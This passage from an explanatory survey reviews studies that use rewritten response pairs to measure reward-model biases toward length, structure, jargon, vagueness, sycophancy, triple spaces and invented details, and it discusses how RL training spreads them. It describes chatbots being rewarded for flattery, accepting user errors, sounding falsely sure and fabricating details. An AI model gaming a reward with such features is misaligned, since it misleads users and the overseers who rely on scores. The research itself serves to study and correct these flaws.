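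Such a study could be fairly small. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 200 responses give a standard error of about 0.035, which is enough to detect a bias of 0.1. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 per review, and each review took about five minutes. At that rate, 200 edits would take about 17 hours and cost $130. The price per text is more than 500 times that of GPT-4o's rewrites for RATE, and careful edits to long, technical responses would cost even more.

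## What rewritten pairs have shown about reward models and judges

The main studies of real reward models all used rewrites by language models and did not check them against human edits, so their results depend on the rewriting instruction and the model that followed it. This matters most for length, where studies that defined it differently have reached opposite conclusions.

### Length

Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, three public reward models that ranked near the top of the benchmark RewardBench. RATE gave a much smaller effect than the naive estimator for all three. The researchers concluded that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluations. The eight ELI5 answers with printed ArmoRM scores show a similar gap. The four long originals score 0.014 higher on average than the four short ones, but the RATE estimate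 is 0.002.

OffsetBias was designed to correct several suspected biases of FsfairX, including length. According to RATE, the correction achieved less than a naive comparison suggests, and it may have accidentally led the reward model to penalize complexity.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, nevertheless found a strong length pattern in FsfairX, using existing RewardBench response pairs without rewriting them. FsfairX ranked 95.1% of the pairs correctly when the better response was longer, but only 77.9% when it was shorter. The gap probably isn't entirely due to the second group being harder, because GRM, a smaller reward model, did about equally well on both groups (89.9% and 89.3%).

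Both findings about FsfairX can be right, because RATE tries to change only length, while naturally longer responses usually differ in other ways too. Some of the length pattern may come from layout, since FsfairX's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 75.6% when the better response had fewer paragraph breaks than the worse one. Shinoda and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.001 points from the score for each character. This raised accuracy to 85.1% on pairs where the better response was shorter and lowered it by 1.7 percentage points on the others. The improvement doesn't prove that length was the cause, because a length penalty also lowers the scores of responses with other features that tend to accompany length.

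Fein and colleagues used rewriting to make a much larger change. They had Llama 3.1 8B expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. Then they checked how often reward models scored the original and expanded solutions above an incorrect solution of ordinary length. DeBERTa, an older reward model, scored the correct solution higher more often when it was expanded, while several newer models did so less often. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove length bias from training data had overcorrected. Some of the drop could also be due to mistakes that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, introduced when expanding the solutions.

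One of the newer models was Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in Wang and colleagues' bias search. Its scores still rise with length across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Two auditors looking at different results could report opposite length biases in the same reward model.

| Study | How the responses became longer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | GPT-4o lengthened or shortened them and was told to change nothing else | Much smaller effects than the naive estimates |
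| Shinoda and colleagues | They were longer as written | FsfairX is more accurate when the better response is longer |
| Fein and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B expanded maths solutions from 171 to 477 words | DeBERTa rewards the expansion, several newer models penalize it |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o lengthened its own answers and was told to change nothing else | Reward models prefer the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, people in 33.7% |

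The 60.1% win rate in the last row is compatible with a small effect in points. If the score differences follow a bell curve, their average is only about a quarter of their standard deviation. The gap between reward models and people is the more important result.

### Structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to measure that gap for five attributes, with 100 prompts per attribute. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users. For sycophancy, they generated prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw.

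Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the pairs. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three people per pair chose between the two versions. The people were paid online workers, except on vagueness, where the researchers themselves voted because the questions required expertise.

For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model prefers the version with the attribute, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority does. The study reports

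$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is the win rate of the attribute, and miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five attributes.

| Attribute | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Miscalibration |
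|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | About 13–15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Substantial |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |

The reward models' strongest preference was for structured answers, but this is the least worrying one because people share it. Jargon is a bigger problem, even though the reward models preferred it in only 47.5% of the pairs. People preferred it in 20.9%. If the reward models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 49% of the pairs. They actually disagreed on more than 50%, so the reward models didn't distinguish between jargon that people liked and jargon that they disliked.

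Some of the disagreement comes from the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among the three annotators by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Random choices between two responses would score 75%, or slightly less if some people vote for a tie. The annotators reached 85.7% on vagueness but only 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. For those last two attributes, the majority on any single pair depends largely on which three people voted. Miscalibration also penalizes a simple rule that fits people's overall taste. A reward model that always picked the shorter version would still disagree with the majority on 33.7% of the length pairs. The overall rates, 60.1% against 33.7%, are more reliable evidence of a length problem than disagreement on individual pairs.

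LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models looked better, but the rewrites tested only an agreeable tone. Fein and colleagues tested agreement with errors by adding a wrong answer to the user's message, using only questions on which the reward model otherwise scored the right answer highest. The five reward models still preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A reward model can therefore score flattery much as people do and still reward a chatbot for accepting a user's mistake.

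Bharadwaj and colleagues always started from an ordinary GPT-4o answer, added the attribute in the first rewrite and removed it in the second. They treated the original answers as lacking the attribute, so their results are closest to the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU). GPT-4o always rewrote the version without the attribute twice and the version with it once. If a second rewrite raises scores, the study understates how much the attribute raises them.

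The paper's appendix also prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, because reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of the pairs, which would be unlikely if both versions were equally structured.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs

Rewritten pairs can also be used to correct a reward model through further training. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response had a given attribute, and had GPT-4o add it to the response that annotators had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute. For structure and jargon, they also added ordinary examples. The reward models had to learn to score the rejected response below the preferred one even though it now had the attribute.

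These training pairs come from a single rewrite, so a reward model could also learn to penalize GPT-4o's habits. That shortcut is unlikely to explain the test results, because GPT-4o rewrote both versions in each test pair. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
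| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also helped, reducing the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%.

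Miscalibration went up for structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the reward models had preferred these attributes no more often than people did, and the training reduced that preference. This is predictable when the attribute is added only to rejected responses, which trains a reward model to penalize lists even when people want one. Both increases could be due to chance, because their intervals include zero. However, the intervals were calculated as if the results before and after training came from separate samples. Both sets of results come from the same 100 pairs, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise. Either way, it makes sense to measure what people prefer first and correct only the attributes that a reward model overvalues.

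Further training can also help for reasons unrelated to the rewrites. When He and colleagues fine-tuned FsfairX on rewritten pairs with superficial behaviours, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8% on RewardHackBench, which tests whether such behaviours mislead reward models. As a control, they trained it on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, which raised its accuracy to 74.8%, about 60% of the gain. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models only with the originals, so some of their improvement may also have come from the extra training rather than the rewrites.

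### Triple spaces and invented details

Researchers had chosen all the attributes so far in advance. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model look for new ones. It read groups of responses with their scores from the reward model Skywork-V2-8B and proposed attributes that might explain the high scores. After each round of tests, it suggested variations on the attributes that the reward model favored most and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favored least.

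The search that led to triple spaces began with a typo in one of the sampled responses. The typo suggested that spelling mistakes might raise the score, but they lowered it by 0.40 points. Doubling words, a variation on this idea, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. Each figure comes from a small batch of prompts, so the differences between them mean little. The judge almost never preferred the text with triple spaces.

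A search that tests hundreds of attributes on a few dozen prompts each will find some that appear to be rewarded only by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the 17 best candidates, which came from 7 of their 20 topics, on prompts that the search had not used. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may still be real biases, because the final test was strict and each candidate had to pass it twice.

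The reward model also had a more harmful preference for invented details about events that never happened. Adding them raised a response's score by 2.52 ± 0.51 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with that lead has a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge chose the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

The original responses may have contributed to the size of this effect. They came from a mix of mostly small chatbots, and the printed examples for this topic are single-sentence refusals, like the one about *Baldur's Gate 3*. A reward model might give a higher score to such a short answer with almost anything added. Adding a sentence of similar length that invents nothing, such as a suggestion to read the developer's patch notes, would test this. If that raised the score as much, the problem would be more that the reward model scores short refusals low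 than that it rewards invention.

Fein and colleagues found a related preference without using a rewriter, by comparing direct answers with answers that began with the fixed phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both answers were wrong, all five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, preferred the direct one. When only the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Like the preference for invented details, this preference favors a chatbot that sounds sure when it doesn't know.

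### Explaining single comparisons

He and colleagues test a proposed explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. They used the results to train a small language model, RewardExplainer, to propose better explanations. They then evaluated it on 300 new pairs, with three proposals per pair. The table shows the results for FsfairX.

| Source of the proposals | Passed both tests | Matched the higher-scoring response |
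|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of attributes, as in Jiang and colleagues' method | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer (best version) | 48.4% | 91.6% |

For the last column, a language model read each proposal and chose the response that fit it better. RewardExplainer's proposals nearly always described the winning response, but fewer than half described something that moved the score as predicted in both directions, so a proposal can fit the winner without explaining why it won. RewardExplainer's best results for two other reward models were 41.4% and 45.3%.

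Edits with random effects would pass each test about half the time and both tests about a quarter of the time. The fixed list did worse than that, so some failures probably come from behaviours that the rewriter couldn't add or remove, or from edits that didn't change the score. Some passes may also be misleading, because an explainer that learns from rewriting tests may learn to propose behaviours that one kind of rewriter adds in a way that raises scores. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the training rewrites and GPT-5 mini wrote the evaluation rewrites, and two models from the same company may share the habits that would cause this.

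A proposal that passes both tests can still leave open whether the reward model is right. In one example, the prompt asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 points to a response that works step by step to v = 24, and 2.4 points to one that just says v = 4. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its score by 3.6 points. Showing one's work is usually helpful, but here it evidently raised the score of a wrong answer.

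### Whether the preference is a fault and whether training spreads it

Calling a reward model's preference a fault requires a standard outside the model. Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge, which is inexpensive but has its own biases. Their search would miss any attribute that both the judge and the reward model overvalue, and the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study overvalued sycophancy. Human votes avoid that problem but are also imperfect. The reward models were close to people on sycophancy, but a developer may want a chatbot to flatter users less than users would choose.

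It is also hard to predict whether a chatbot trained on the scores will pick up an attribute. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that RATE measures the reward model alone and that its link to the trained chatbot's behaviour is unclear. A standard form of reinforcement learning maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. For a given prompt, the odds that a response has the attribute therefore become

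$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(W=1)}{P_{\text{after}}(W=0)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(W=1)}{P_{\text{before}}(W=0)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta} \mid W=1]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta} \mid W=0]}$$

If the attribute adds $\tau$ points to every response's score and is unrelated to anything else that affects the score, the last factor is $e^{\tau/\beta}$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 148. This raises an attribute's frequency from 1% of responses to 60%, but from one in a million to only one in 6,700.

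Real training may not get even that far, because it can reinforce only responses the chatbot produces. A run with 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of including an attribute that appears in one in a million responses. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own findings. None of their sampled responses contained triple spaces, for example. Invented details are a greater concern because chatbots already produce them.

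The last factor in the formula also compares responses as the chatbot writes them, which reintroduces confounding. Training can therefore make an attribute more common even if $\tau$ is zero.

Longer answers after training are weak evidence that the reward model favored length itself. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to pick the best and worst of several responses to each prompt, then trained Llama 3 8B to prefer the best. Its average answer grew from 1,968 to 2,368 characters when FsfairX was the reward model, and to 2,193 with GRM, although GRM had ranked pairs about equally well whichever response was longer.

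Training the same chatbot with and without the suspected preference is more informative. Liu and colleagues did this with RM-Mistral-7B, which they edited to depend less on several attributes, including length and sycophancy. With the original reward model, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words. Claude Sonnet 5's measure of unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while its quality rating barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the edited reward model, the answers averaged 285 words, verbosity was 0.58 and quality was 4.53. Llama 3.2 3B also became wordier with the original reward model (from 301 to 318 words) but not with the edited one (291 words). The original reward model's preferences therefore affected both chatbots, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the preference for length from the effects of the others that the edit weakened.
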